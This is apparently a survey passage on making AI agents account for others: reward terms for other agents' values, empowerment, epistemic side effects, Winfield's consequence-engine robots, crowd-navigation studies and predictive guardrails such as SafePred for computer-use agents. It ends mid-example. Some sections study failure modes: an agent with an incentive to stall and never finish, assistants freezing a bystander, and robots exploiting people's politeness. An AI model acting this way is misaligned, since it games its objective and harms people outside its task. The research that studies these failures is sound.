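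The losses-only rule allows some harms because it compares totals. The preprint of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it. For example, an agent could break the next cook's mug and compensate by preheating the oven.

A fourth version uses abilities instead of values. It describes a skill as an *option*, which consists of the states where someone can begin it, a policy for carrying it out, and a condition for stopping. The agent earns a bonus for finishing in a state where the others can begin the options they are likely to attempt.

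In the test of this version, the acting agent collects a parcel from a locked mail room and must leave the key in one of three places. Five others may need the key, and each has access to different rooms. With $\alpha_2=1$, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With $\alpha_2=5$, it walked to a room open to four of them, and with $\alpha_2=25$, it went all the way to the common area, which all five could reach. The coefficient sets how much of its own time the agent will give up to make the key available to more of the others. At $\alpha_2=5$, raising the share who can get the key from 40% to 80% is worth two steps.

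### Four meals in a shared kitchen

The main experiment compares three agents in a small kitchen, where every action carries a penalty of 1. The first has no auxiliary reward. The second assumes that it will be the next user, as in the future-task method but without that method's baseline policy. The third uses the next user's own value function with the expected-value rule and both coefficients set to 1. In each cell below, the first number is how many extra steps the acting agent took compared with only doing its task, and the second is how many extra steps the next user needed compared with starting from an untouched kitchen.

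| Agent | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| Imagines itself as the next user | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Uses the next user's values | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario, an agent that leaves the fridge open ruins the remaining ingredients. Both agents that look ahead use a step to close it. The two users have the same abilities here, so imagining oneself as the next user works well.

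In the peanut scenario, the acting agent's cooking contaminates the kitchen. Cleaning takes one step and is enough for a cook without allergies, but a cook with an allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. The next cook has an allergy and the acting agent does not. An agent that imagines itself returning has no reason to take the second step, so it only cleans, and the next cook cannot cook. In the salt scenario, a tall agent that imagines itself returning may put the salt on the top shelf, where the shorter next user needs an extra step to get it. Looking further ahead would not correct either mistake, because the agent predicts the state of the kitchen correctly but evaluates it by its own needs instead of the next user's.

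In the cookies scenario, both agents turn on an oven they don't need, which takes them one extra step and saves the next user two. Under the losses-only rule, the agent would have had no reason to do this favour.

In these tests, the acting agent knew the next user's value function exactly. The tests therefore show that an agent with correct information about another person's needs changes its behaviour in the right way, but they don't show that an agent could obtain that information.

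### How much to care

In Craft-World, a larger grid modelled on Minecraft, two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box from wood with a hammer in a locked factory that has only one key. When the caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can never make its box. With a small positive coefficient, the first agent puts the key back on its way out, which lowers its own reward little or not at all. With a large one, it brings extra materials to the factory for the second agent, although delivering extra wood lowers its reward by 12 on top of the penalty for walking. The second agent gains only a little from this, and the average reward of the two falls.

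Suppose an agent gives its own reward a weight of $\alpha_1=1$ and another agent's reward a weight of $\alpha_2$. It will give up at most $\alpha_2$ units of its own reward to increase the other agent's reward by one unit. If the weights are equal, it stops helping when it would lose more than the other agent would gain. If $\alpha_2>1$, it can give up more than the other agent gains, which lowers their combined reward.

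The 2021 preprint also reports a version in which both agents act at the same time and the first receives a share of the second's reward at every step. The second agent still follows a fixed policy.

| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | Acting agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

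Returning the key leaves the acting agent 1 worse off and the other 90 better off, so it becomes worthwhile as soon as $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the acting agent also lets the other use the key first. This leaves the acting agent 8 worse off and the other 8 better off, so the total doesn't change. In this grid, at least, a very small $\alpha_2$ was enough to produce almost all the benefit of caring about the other agent.

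The acting agent can also weight each affected party separately. In another test, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1. If it gives agent 2 a weight of 0, it tramples the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10, it loses 50 to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the long way round.

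The fence makes sense only at the highest weight. Keeping agent 3 out of the garden saves agent 2 a loss of 20, which the acting agent counts as 20 at a weight of 1 and as 200 at a weight of 10. Agent 3 has to take extra steps because of this preference, though it had no say in it.

### Judging another's position by one's own experience

If nobody supplies the others' value functions, the agent can try to make do with its own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, take their cue from the golden rule. Their agent learns the value of actions from its own rewards in the ordinary way. It also constructs an imaginary state $s^{\mathrm{emp}}$ in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and asks how good that state would be for itself. A second network learns to predict the mixture

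$$y^{\mathrm{emp}}=\beta\,y+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s^{\mathrm{emp}},a')$$

and the agent acts on its predictions. Here $y$ is the usual estimate of the agent's own return, $Q$ is the value it has learned for each action, and $\beta$ is its selfishness.

In one experiment, a robot shares a grid with a randomly moving cat. When they collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns 1 for every step it survives, and its reward doesn't account for what happens to the cat. A selfish robot often harmed the cat, which helped it survive longer because the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots did less harm because they had learned that collisions were bad for themselves and applied this to the cat. They learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without hurting it.

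In a second grid, a robot and a human collect batteries, and each additional battery that either one collects is worth 0.1 less to them than their previous one. The division was most equal with a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took less than the human.

The method works in both grids because the two parties want the same things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may find it rewarding to plug itself into a wall, while a cat would not. In the peanut kitchen, an agent without an allergy would likewise misjudge the harm to someone who has one, because swapping places changes where the agent stands but not what it can eat. The researchers suggest inferring the other's rewards from its behaviour, or letting the other signal when it has suffered a large loss. They also acknowledge that they coded the place-swapping step by hand and that it sometimes used the cat's position when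 the robot could not see the cat.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, try to remove the dependence on shared tasks. They describe their method as self-imagination combined with *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe and feel. The agent learns values $Q_i$ for a number of random reward functions, as in attainable utility preservation, and then evaluates them from the other's position:

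$$R_{\mathrm{emp}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q_i(s^{\mathrm{other}},a)-Q_i(s^{\mathrm{other}},\varnothing)\right)$$

The term is positive if the action leaves someone in the other agent's position better able to pursue arbitrary goals than doing nothing would. A separate penalty for reducing the acting agent's own prospects discourages needless damage when nobody else is around.

The test comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. An agent has to reach a goal on a small grid with vats, some of which may have a person inside. When an empty vat stood on the route, an agent trained on the task reward alone left 4% of vats intact, and an agent trained with the full method left 99% intact. When the person was off the route, the task-only agent rescued nobody, and the full method rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes. An agent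 with the empathy term but no damage penalty also rescued the person, but it smashed nearly every vat in the level where nobody needed saving. The place-swapping agent of Bussmann and colleagues performed poorly when a rescue required a detour.

Tong and colleagues say their method applies more widely than *Be Considerate* because their agent doesn't need access to anyone else's rewards. However, the estimate doesn't reflect what the particular person affected wants, and it assumes that actions in the same environment have similar results for everyone. The agent in the grid had the relevant experience because it could climb into a vat and get stuck itself. But a tall agent would learn from its own experience that the top shelf is easy to reach, even if other people can't reach it. The method also doesn't represent beliefs, despite the reference to theory of mind.

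### Preserving what a person can do

Another approach is to leave a person's wishes aside and protect their control over their surroundings. *Empowerment* measures that control. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(\vec{A}_T\mid s)} I\big[\vec{A}_T;S_T\mid s\big]$$

where $\vec{A}_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions by the person, $S_T$ is the state that results, and $I$ is the *mutual information* between them, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. If every action has one definite result, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different end states the person can bring about. Someone who can produce eight end states has three bits of empowerment, and someone who gets the same result whatever they do has none.

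This measure detects the harm that the previous section's measures missed. When the agent moves the other team's folder to a disk that only the agent can open, the team can no longer open, edit or copy the files, so its empowerment falls immediately.

Du and colleagues add a weighted term for the person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. They tested this in a grid where a simulated person stood trapped between four blocks that only the assistant could move. A second assistant instead inferred the person's goal from their movements. When it had two candidate goals and one was correct, it succeeded every time, and the person then needed 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate was 55% when neither candidate was correct and 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failures, it put a block on the real goal, and the person then stood next to the block, unable to do anything that would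 have revealed the mistake. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took longer, averaging 4.8 steps.

In another experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. They succeeded 33% of the time with a copilot trained for empowerment and 17% of the time with one trained without it. The first copilot roughly approximated empowerment by measuring how widely the craft's position varied after ten random sequences of actions. When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a stable craft high above the ground has the most options. Keeping a person's options open can therefore conflict with helping them reach a particular goal, such as landing.

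The estimate becomes difficult in larger worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports that, on moderately and highly complex versions of an obstacle grid, the method from *AvE* performed worse than an assistant acting at random, while a newer estimator did much better. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. It trains the assistant to complete the code that is predictable from what the human has written and to leave the less obvious decisions to the human.

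Alamdari and colleagues object that empowerment may depend on features of the world that nobody wants to control. A team on the server gains nothing from being able to rearrange a thousand junk files, but the formula counts every arrangement. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure based on the range of goals a person can attain. The measure also accounts for what the person knows about the AI agent's actions and expects of other people.

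### Changing what others know or believe

A person's knowledge matters to the estimate because an agent can harm someone without taking anything from them. Suppose the disk cleaner moves the folder to a disk that the other team can open, but doesn't tell them. The team is still able to open its files but can't find them. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title as the term for changes in what others know or believe that are not part of the agent's objective.

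An agent can create a false belief by misinforming someone, by acting in a way that observers misread, or by secretly changing something that people remember correctly. It can create ignorance by moving things to unknown places. Even a true belief can do harm. In one example, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed during a pandemic. His virtual assistant corrects him, so he goes there and catches the disease.

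Accounting for such effects requires a value for the final state that depends on what the affected person has observed. Klassen and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with $V(h,s')$, where $h$ is the history of the person's observations. The history is included because it determines how the person will act, while the state determines how the world will change next.

The experiments testing this use a kitchen with two cupboards. The robot sees everything, while the human cannot see into closed cupboards and does not watch the robot work. In the first three experiments, the robot takes utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, and must put them somewhere when it finishes. It doesn't know whether the human will need the utensils or the dishes. The table gives the change in the human's reward, where each step lowers the reward by 1.

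| What the human faces | Accounts for the human's limited view | No auxiliary reward | Assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Needs the dishes, but checks only one cupboard | 0 | task impossible | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Expired food behind a cupboard door | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The robot with no auxiliary reward put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot that assumed the human could see everything used the right-hand cupboard, the handiest place for someone who knew where to look. Only the robot that considered the human's limited view put each item back where the human expected it, which lowered the robot's own reward by 4.

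In the wet-floor experiment, the two other robots knocked over the sign and the human slipped, while the successful robot walked around the sign. In the last experiment, the two other robots left a cupboard open, and the human found the food, ate it and fell ill. The successful robot closed the cupboard door. It weighted the human's reward about four times as heavily as its own. The researchers wrote the human's possible policies by hand.

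The method represents beliefs only through their effect on the human's reward, so it cannot penalize a false belief that does not lower that reward. Klassen and colleagues consider this a gap because some people think deception is bad in itself. They add that false beliefs are sometimes acceptable, as when parents tell children about the tooth fairy, and that nobody has yet worked out the principles that distinguish acceptable false beliefs from unacceptable ones.

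### An incentive never to finish

In *Be Considerate*, the agent receives the others' score only when it finishes. If the next cook needs 20 steps, with a reward of −1 per step, the final state is worth −20 even if the kitchen is spotless. An agent that isn't penalized for waiting would therefore score higher by staying in the kitchen and never finishing.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the expected-value rule cannot make an agent wait forever instead of finishing if there is no discounting, the agent loses some reward at every step, and some policy is certain to finish. Waiting forever then brings an infinite loss, so any policy that is certain to finish is better. The proof does not extend to discounted rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a loss of 1 per step, an agent that waits forever loses only 100 in total. If $\alpha_2$ is 10, it loses nearly 200 by finishing, so it has a reason to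 stall. If a designer subtracted the starting value from the score, an agent that had harmed nobody would lose nothing by finishing, but one that had done damage could still gain by delaying the penalty.

### Wrong estimates and incomparable scales

All these calculations depend on accurate value functions. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate distribution over value functions can make the agent fail to accommodate others or actively harm them. In the preprint, they suggest that designers could build the distribution by watching the environment over time, running simulations or asking many people. Designers could then test the policy in varied simulations, though Alamdari and colleagues don't consider this foolproof. Klassen and colleagues propose inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behavior. They also observe that the agent needs only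 the average of the possible value functions, not the whole distribution.

That simplification does not apply to the worst-case rule, which is particularly vulnerable to error. Under this rule, the agent considers every function with a probability above zero, so one absurd guess about what somebody might want can determine the decision.

Even when value functions are correct, adding them up may not be meaningful. Multiplying every reward in a team's value function by ten leaves the team's best policy unchanged, because its options keep their order, but makes the team count ten times as much in the acting agent's sum. The acting agent therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone how one party's loss compares with another's. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem. They suggest that the caring coefficients could put everyone on a common scale, but admit that suitable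 values may be hard to determine.

The version based on options avoids the problem because it records only whether each skill is available. Unless the designer weights the skills, it treats them all alike, so a team that can no longer run its payroll counts the same as one that can no longer change its desktop background.

### Who is counted

Anyone whose value function is missing from the set gets zero weight. This omission matters most for assistants, because a designer who makes an assistant care about its user may believe that this solves the problem of indifference. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this omission by adding a bystander to the usual pair of assistant and user. They trained assistants on small random grids with boxes and walls, either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They then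 measured how often these assistants left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

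These rates depend partly on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the blocking box in place because the user never needs that corner. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so the measure counts leaving it there as disempowerment. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, this would not count as a loss for the bystander, but the freezing would still count as harm.

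Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective with equal weight raised that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues say that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize, and that an assistant would need to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

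Other work considers larger groups. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses principles like those of welfare economics to derive an objective for whole populations, combining people's power fairly across individuals and over time. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present their method as a way to respect people who hold different values. Their 2021 preprint would even include passive systems such as the climate and waterways. A formula with a weight for each party can accommodate any of these choices, but the researchers warn that someone could set the weights to treat people unfairly or to harm them on purpose.

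### Others who respond

People also adapt to the agents around them, but most of these methods assume that they don't. In *Be Considerate*, the other agents follow fixed policies even when they act at the same time as the learning agent. Alamdari and colleagues accept that agents in the real world don't generally take turns, but give the example of a household robot that works while the residents are out as a case where they roughly do. Yang and colleagues also keep the bystander's policy fixed. They argue that this is enough to show that disempowerment can arise in a simple setting, and leave adaptive bystanders for future work.

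The assumption can fail in both directions. If the disk cleaner keeps moving a team's files, the team may start keeping private copies, and its later losses will be smaller than the value function predicts. If the cleaner spares recently opened files, teams may learn to open every file once a week, and the server fills up. The agent's estimate of what each file is worth then becomes less accurate because people know it is estimating.

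## Robots that simulate their actions and the reactions of others

A robot that moves among people has only seconds to predict their movements together with its own and act on the prediction. Someone walking towards it may respond by stopping, stepping aside or carrying on, and whether the robot's move is harmful depends on which they do. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, made such predictions by giving a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. They called the mechanism a *consequence engine*.

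### The consequence engine

A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and of everyone near it, and the engine copies these into the simulator. The engine then takes the robot's possible next actions one at a time, simulates the robot carrying out each one while the others keep moving, and scores how dangerous the outcome is for each party. Once every action has been scored, a layer of rules picks out the acceptable ones and passes them to the robot's ordinary controller, which selects one and executes it. The controller can also run without the engine.

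Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with the example of a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall 10.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person's score is the same for every action, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the person, whatever the danger to itself. In this example it turns right and bumps into the person, since a collision is better than a fall.

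Under this rule, any reduction in the person's danger outweighs any danger to the robot, whereas a caring coefficient would trade one off against the other. The rule also has no baseline, so it scores standing still like the other three actions, and standing still scores badly because the person falls. An impact measure with an inaction baseline would penalize the rescue, as it did with the vase on the conveyor belt.

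In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield describes the engine as a governor that blocks bad actions without ever specifying what the robot should do. This distinction matters less when only one action is left, as at the hole, where the engine blocks three of the four actions and so in effect selects the collision.

The researchers used small wheeled robots called e-pucks and ran the simulator on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. The engine restarted about twice a second. Because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half-second cycle, enough to follow about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. The robot could travel at most a metre in 10 seconds.

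The 30 actions were moves to points on a grid around the hole and the goal. Because there were so many, the researchers scored them with a sum of terms instead of the small table. One term favoured points near the goal, and a stronger one favoured points near anyone the simulation showed to be in danger. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, note that the weights in this sum still gave the person priority.

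### One person in danger, then two

The experiments used a virtual hole, a 60 cm square that the robot could sense. Another e-puck acted as a proxy for the person. The proxy could avoid obstacles but could not sense the hole, and it drove straight towards the hole. In every run, the robot left its route and moved into the proxy's path, which triggered the proxy's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole. The robot then continued to its goal.

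Winfield and colleagues then added a second proxy, as far from the hole as the first. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued both proxies 3 times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield says that when the robot saved neither, it clearly had time to save one. The videos showed it starting towards one proxy, detecting the danger to the other, changing course and arriving too late for both.

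The engine keeps no memory from one cycle to the next. This helps when there is one proxy, because each new simulation corrects the errors of the last, and the predictions improve as the two robots approach each other. With two proxies, however, the robot can abandon a rescue it has begun. Most of the successes occurred because small random differences in starting position or timing led the engine to detect one danger before the other.

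The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the proxies because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on one. It is reasonable to want ethicists to set priorities between people, but this is a less convincing reason to have no tie-break at all. A robot that chose at random and stuck to its choice would have favoured neither proxy, and would probably have saved one in most of those 14 runs.

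Experiments cover only the situations that happen to arise, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a program that a model checker could examine in every possible run. They had to shrink the world to a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At every step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but not that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Dennis and colleagues could prove a narrower result, that a person never falls in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. This guarantee is about the decision rule, so with real robots and people it would hold only as far as the robot's beliefs were correct and people moved as they do in the model.

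### Adding orders

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to Nao humanoid robots, again with one robot as a proxy for the person. The proxy could give spoken orders. Two tables marked places in the arena, and the researchers designated one of these places as dangerous. The other robot had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third.

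| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its preset goal is dangerous, and the proxy stands still | Went to the safe table instead |
| The proxy also orders it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The proxy walks towards the dangerous table | Stopped the proxy, then went to its own goal |
| The proxy does so after ordering the robot to the other table | Stopped the proxy, then carried out the order |

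Vanderelst and Winfield plot five trials of each experiment. They calculated each party's safety from its predicted final distance $d$ to the dangerous place:

$$I=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

Safety is about 0.08 at the dangerous place itself and about 0.92 half a metre away. If an action leaves the person's safety above 0.75, the action's score depends only on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot obeys. Otherwise, the score equals the person's safety. Safety reaches 0.75 about 36 cm from the dangerous place, so the robot ignores differences in the person's safety beyond that distance.

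This engine ran about once a second and compared at most five actions, while the e-puck compared about 30. The robot could go to either table or to one of three points on the person's predicted path. The designers kept the list short partly because of evidence that people consider only two or three strategies at a time. But the three points on the path are where the robot can stop the person, so the designers had already included the rescue among its options. The robot could also walk more than twice as fast as the proxy, which gave it time to get there.

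### The corridor experiment

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested the engine in a more crowded setting. An e-puck had to cross an arena 2.2 m long and 1 m wide while five others drove around at random, bouncing off the walls and each other. The researchers compared these five to pedestrians absorbed in their phones. An action counted as dangerous if another robot came within 22 cm in the simulation, and the penalty for danger outweighed any progress towards the goal.

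The baseline was a robot that drove straight ahead and swerved only when its short-range sensors detected something. Each version made 54 runs with real robots and 88 in simulation. The table gives the averages for the real robots.

| | Without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

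In the runs done entirely in simulation, the engine reduced the share of time in danger from 22.3% to 0.3%. Less danger remained than with real robots because the engine's simulator and the simulated world were the same program, whereas the forecasts for real robots contained errors.

This is good evidence that simulating ahead works better than reacting late, provided the simulator is accurate. The simulator in this experiment was unusually accurate because a motion-capture system gave it every robot's position and the simulated robots ran exactly the same control code as the real ones. A robot moving among pedestrians would not have an exact model of how they behave. Blum and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that simple rules describe people fairly well in some situations, such as walking along a pavement or escaping in a panic.

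The horizon has to be short to save computing time and because forecast errors grow the further ahead the engine simulates. A long simulation is also more likely to run into danger whatever the robot does, which can leave the robot with no action that looks safe. Blum and colleagues therefore let the horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds for each action, lengthening it after a safe result and shortening it after a dangerous one.

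Within that horizon, the engine simulates a single action to the end and does not allow for the robot changing its plan halfway. Simulating every possible change would multiply the number of simulations at each step. This simplification is acceptable when the robot can choose again half a second later, but it would miss a plan whose first step looks bad and whose second step makes up for it. The short horizon suits robots moving across a floor, where most harm happens within seconds. It would miss later harm, such as a robot blocking a fire exit when a fire starts more than 15 seconds later.

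### When the other party is also predicting

In all these experiments, the others react to the robot only when it gets close. Blum and colleagues expected a deadlock if two robots used the engine at once. Each would predict that the other would carry on as before, so both would move out of the way and then both would move back, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. They thought noise would probably break the deadlock.

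The robot predicts wrongly because it treats the other robot as a moving object. An agent could instead consider what the other is trying to do. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that does this. Two agents start at opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and have to swap places. The shortest route for both runs through the centre, and if they try to enter the same square, they are permanently stuck there.

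Without theory of mind, each agent can see where the other is but expects it to move at random. Both head for the centre and get stuck. With theory of mind, an agent keeps two sets of beliefs, its own and those it attributes to the other, and it predicts the other's action $a^o$ from the other's preferences $C^o$:

$$Q(a^o)\propto \exp\left(-G(a^o\mid C^o)\right)$$

$G$ is the *expected free energy*, a score that is lower for actions likely to bring about preferred outcomes or useful information. The planner assigns higher probabilities to actions that better serve the other agent's goal. For each of these actions, it evaluates the planning agent's options, predicts what both agents would observe and believe afterwards, and repeats the process up to three steps ahead. It then works backwards through the resulting tree to choose the first move.

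When Pitliya and colleagues gave this planner to one of the two agents, that agent predicted that the other would go through the centre, and it took a longer route around. Both reached their goals. The agent avoided collisions because getting stuck would have kept it from its own goal, not because anyone had programmed it to avoid them.

The agent uses the other agent's preferences only to predict what the other will do, not to judge the result. If a collision had stopped only the other agent, the first would have had no reason to go around.

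The example is also small. The planner knew the other agent's goal in advance, and Pitliya and colleagues report no averages over repeated runs. The computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. More importantly, the other agent did not reason about the planner in return. If both had used this planner, each would have wrongly expected the other to take the centre, and both would have gone around. Pitliya and colleagues leave to future work cases with several such agents and deeper reasoning, in which the planner considers what the other agent thinks the planner believes.

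### Tests with people

A planner that ignores people's reactions to the robot can get stuck in a crowd, because every path looks blocked if nobody will make room. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that computes the robot's path and people's responses to it together. It assumes that each person keeps as close as possible to their intended speed and direction while avoiding collisions, including with the robot. It looks 2 seconds ahead, replans ten times a second and models the reactions of only the two people likely to reach the robot soonest. It treats everyone else as a stationary obstacle.

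On a university campus in Munich, the robot covered 6.73 km in 1 hour and 51 minutes, and operators had to take over 49 times, or about once every 2.3 minutes. More than half of the takeovers happened on pavements, and Samavi and colleagues think this was because the robot could not detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the kerb. The planner can run among real pedestrians, but the team had not yet compared it with other planners, so the trial does not show whether modelling pedestrians' reactions helped.

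Modelling reactions can also lead a robot to drive straight at people. If it predicts that they will jump out of its way, the plan looks safe, and it carries no penalty unless the planner counts their detour against it. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) avoids this problem by testing its robot in a simulated crowd of 20 people who avoid each other but never react to the robot. This prevents the robot from exploiting people's politeness, but also from learning when they would willingly make room.

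In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested how far robots can count on cooperation. Eighty people, in pairs, built towers from blocks at tables around a cramped workspace while a robot drove between the tables. The study ran in Michigan and Toulouse, with a different robot at each site. Every pair worked alongside five versions of the robot's controller, which differed only in how they predicted people's movements. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep their current speed and direction. The fourth used a neural network trained on human movement, and the fifth assumed that people and the robot would share the work of avoiding each other.

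People often did not return the robot's cooperation, which made the robot perform worse. The more sophisticated models that relied on cooperation did not improve on the simpler ones. Forecast accuracy, usually measured as the average distance between predicted and actual positions, was also a poor guide to how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. One reason is that forecasts with the same average error can have different effects. A forecast that is 30 cm off to the side may wrongly place a person in the robot's path or wrongly place them outside it, and only the second mistake leads to a collision.

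The study also found that when the robot moved more efficiently, it often did so at the expense of people's efficiency and comfort.

A robot can also make itself easier to predict. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had a robot choose movements that would reveal its intention early. To do so, it needs a model of what a passer-by will conclude from its movement so far, $s$. The probability that the person assigns to an intention $g$ is

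$$P(g\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(-C(s,g)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\left(-C(s,g')/\lambda\right)}$$

where $C(s,g)$ is low if the movement is an efficient way of carrying out $g$, and $\lambda$ represents inattention. Suppose the robot's movement has a cost of 1 if it means to pass on the left and 3 if it means to pass on the right. With $\lambda=1$, the person is 88% sure that it will pass on the left. With $\lambda=10$, as for someone reading a phone, they are only 55% sure.

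In a hallway study with 45 people, Goyal and colleagues compared a robot that signalled its destination with one that signalled which side it meant to pass on. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled the side, especially if it updated its choice as they moved, and they rated it as more competent and less demanding to deal with. This makes sense in a hallway, where the destination is usually obvious and people mainly need to know how to get past. In another study with 45 people, readable movement still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently show this benefit.

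*Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot in the hallway of a residential building and found that people who met it head-on preferred it to start avoiding them well in advance. Early avoidance brought no clear improvement where the view along the hallway was limited, because the robot could not detect people soon enough to start early.

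## Language-model agents that forecast consequences before acting

The robots' simulators worked because moving objects follow rules that can be programmed. Nobody has such a program for an office server, where the effect of deleting a folder depends on which scripts read it and who will need it next week. A large language model can partly fill this gap because its training text contains many accounts of what people did on computers and what happened next. Given a description of the current state and a proposed action, it can serve as a world model by describing a plausible next state and problems that may follow later.

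For the disk cleaner, the prompt could contain the folder listing, a few scripts and the proposed deletion. The model might reply that the deletion will free 40 GB but cause tonight's payroll report to fail, because one of the scripts reads from that folder. It can predict this without anyone programming a rule about payroll reports. But the reply is a guess in words, and if the script is missing from the prompt, the model has little basis for predicting the failure.

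*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes WebDreamer, an early example of a web agent that uses a language model to predict the results of its options before choosing one. The predictions were meant to help the agent complete more tasks rather than to protect other people. A web agent can also look for a good plan by trying actions and going back when they fail, but going back is often impractical on real websites. On three benchmarks, WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that only react to the current page, and it was four to five times as efficient as searching by trial.

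A *predictive guardrail* uses such forecasts to warn about, revise or block unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. A *reactive* guardrail checks only whether an action looks dangerous now. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that sets up a project by changing the computer's system-wide version of Python. The project runs, so a reactive guardrail would probably allow the change. But the change breaks other services that relied on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

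### One action through SafePred

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Before the agent starts, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies, merges duplicates and adds a general policy that every action must serve the task. At each step, SafePred's world model receives the user's task, the agent's current plan and last few steps, a text description of the screen, the proposed action and the policies.

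In one published case, the user wants a script that makes the folder that holds users' files (`/home`) read-only. The agent has typed the script into an editor and proposes to save it, then test it by running it with administrator rights.

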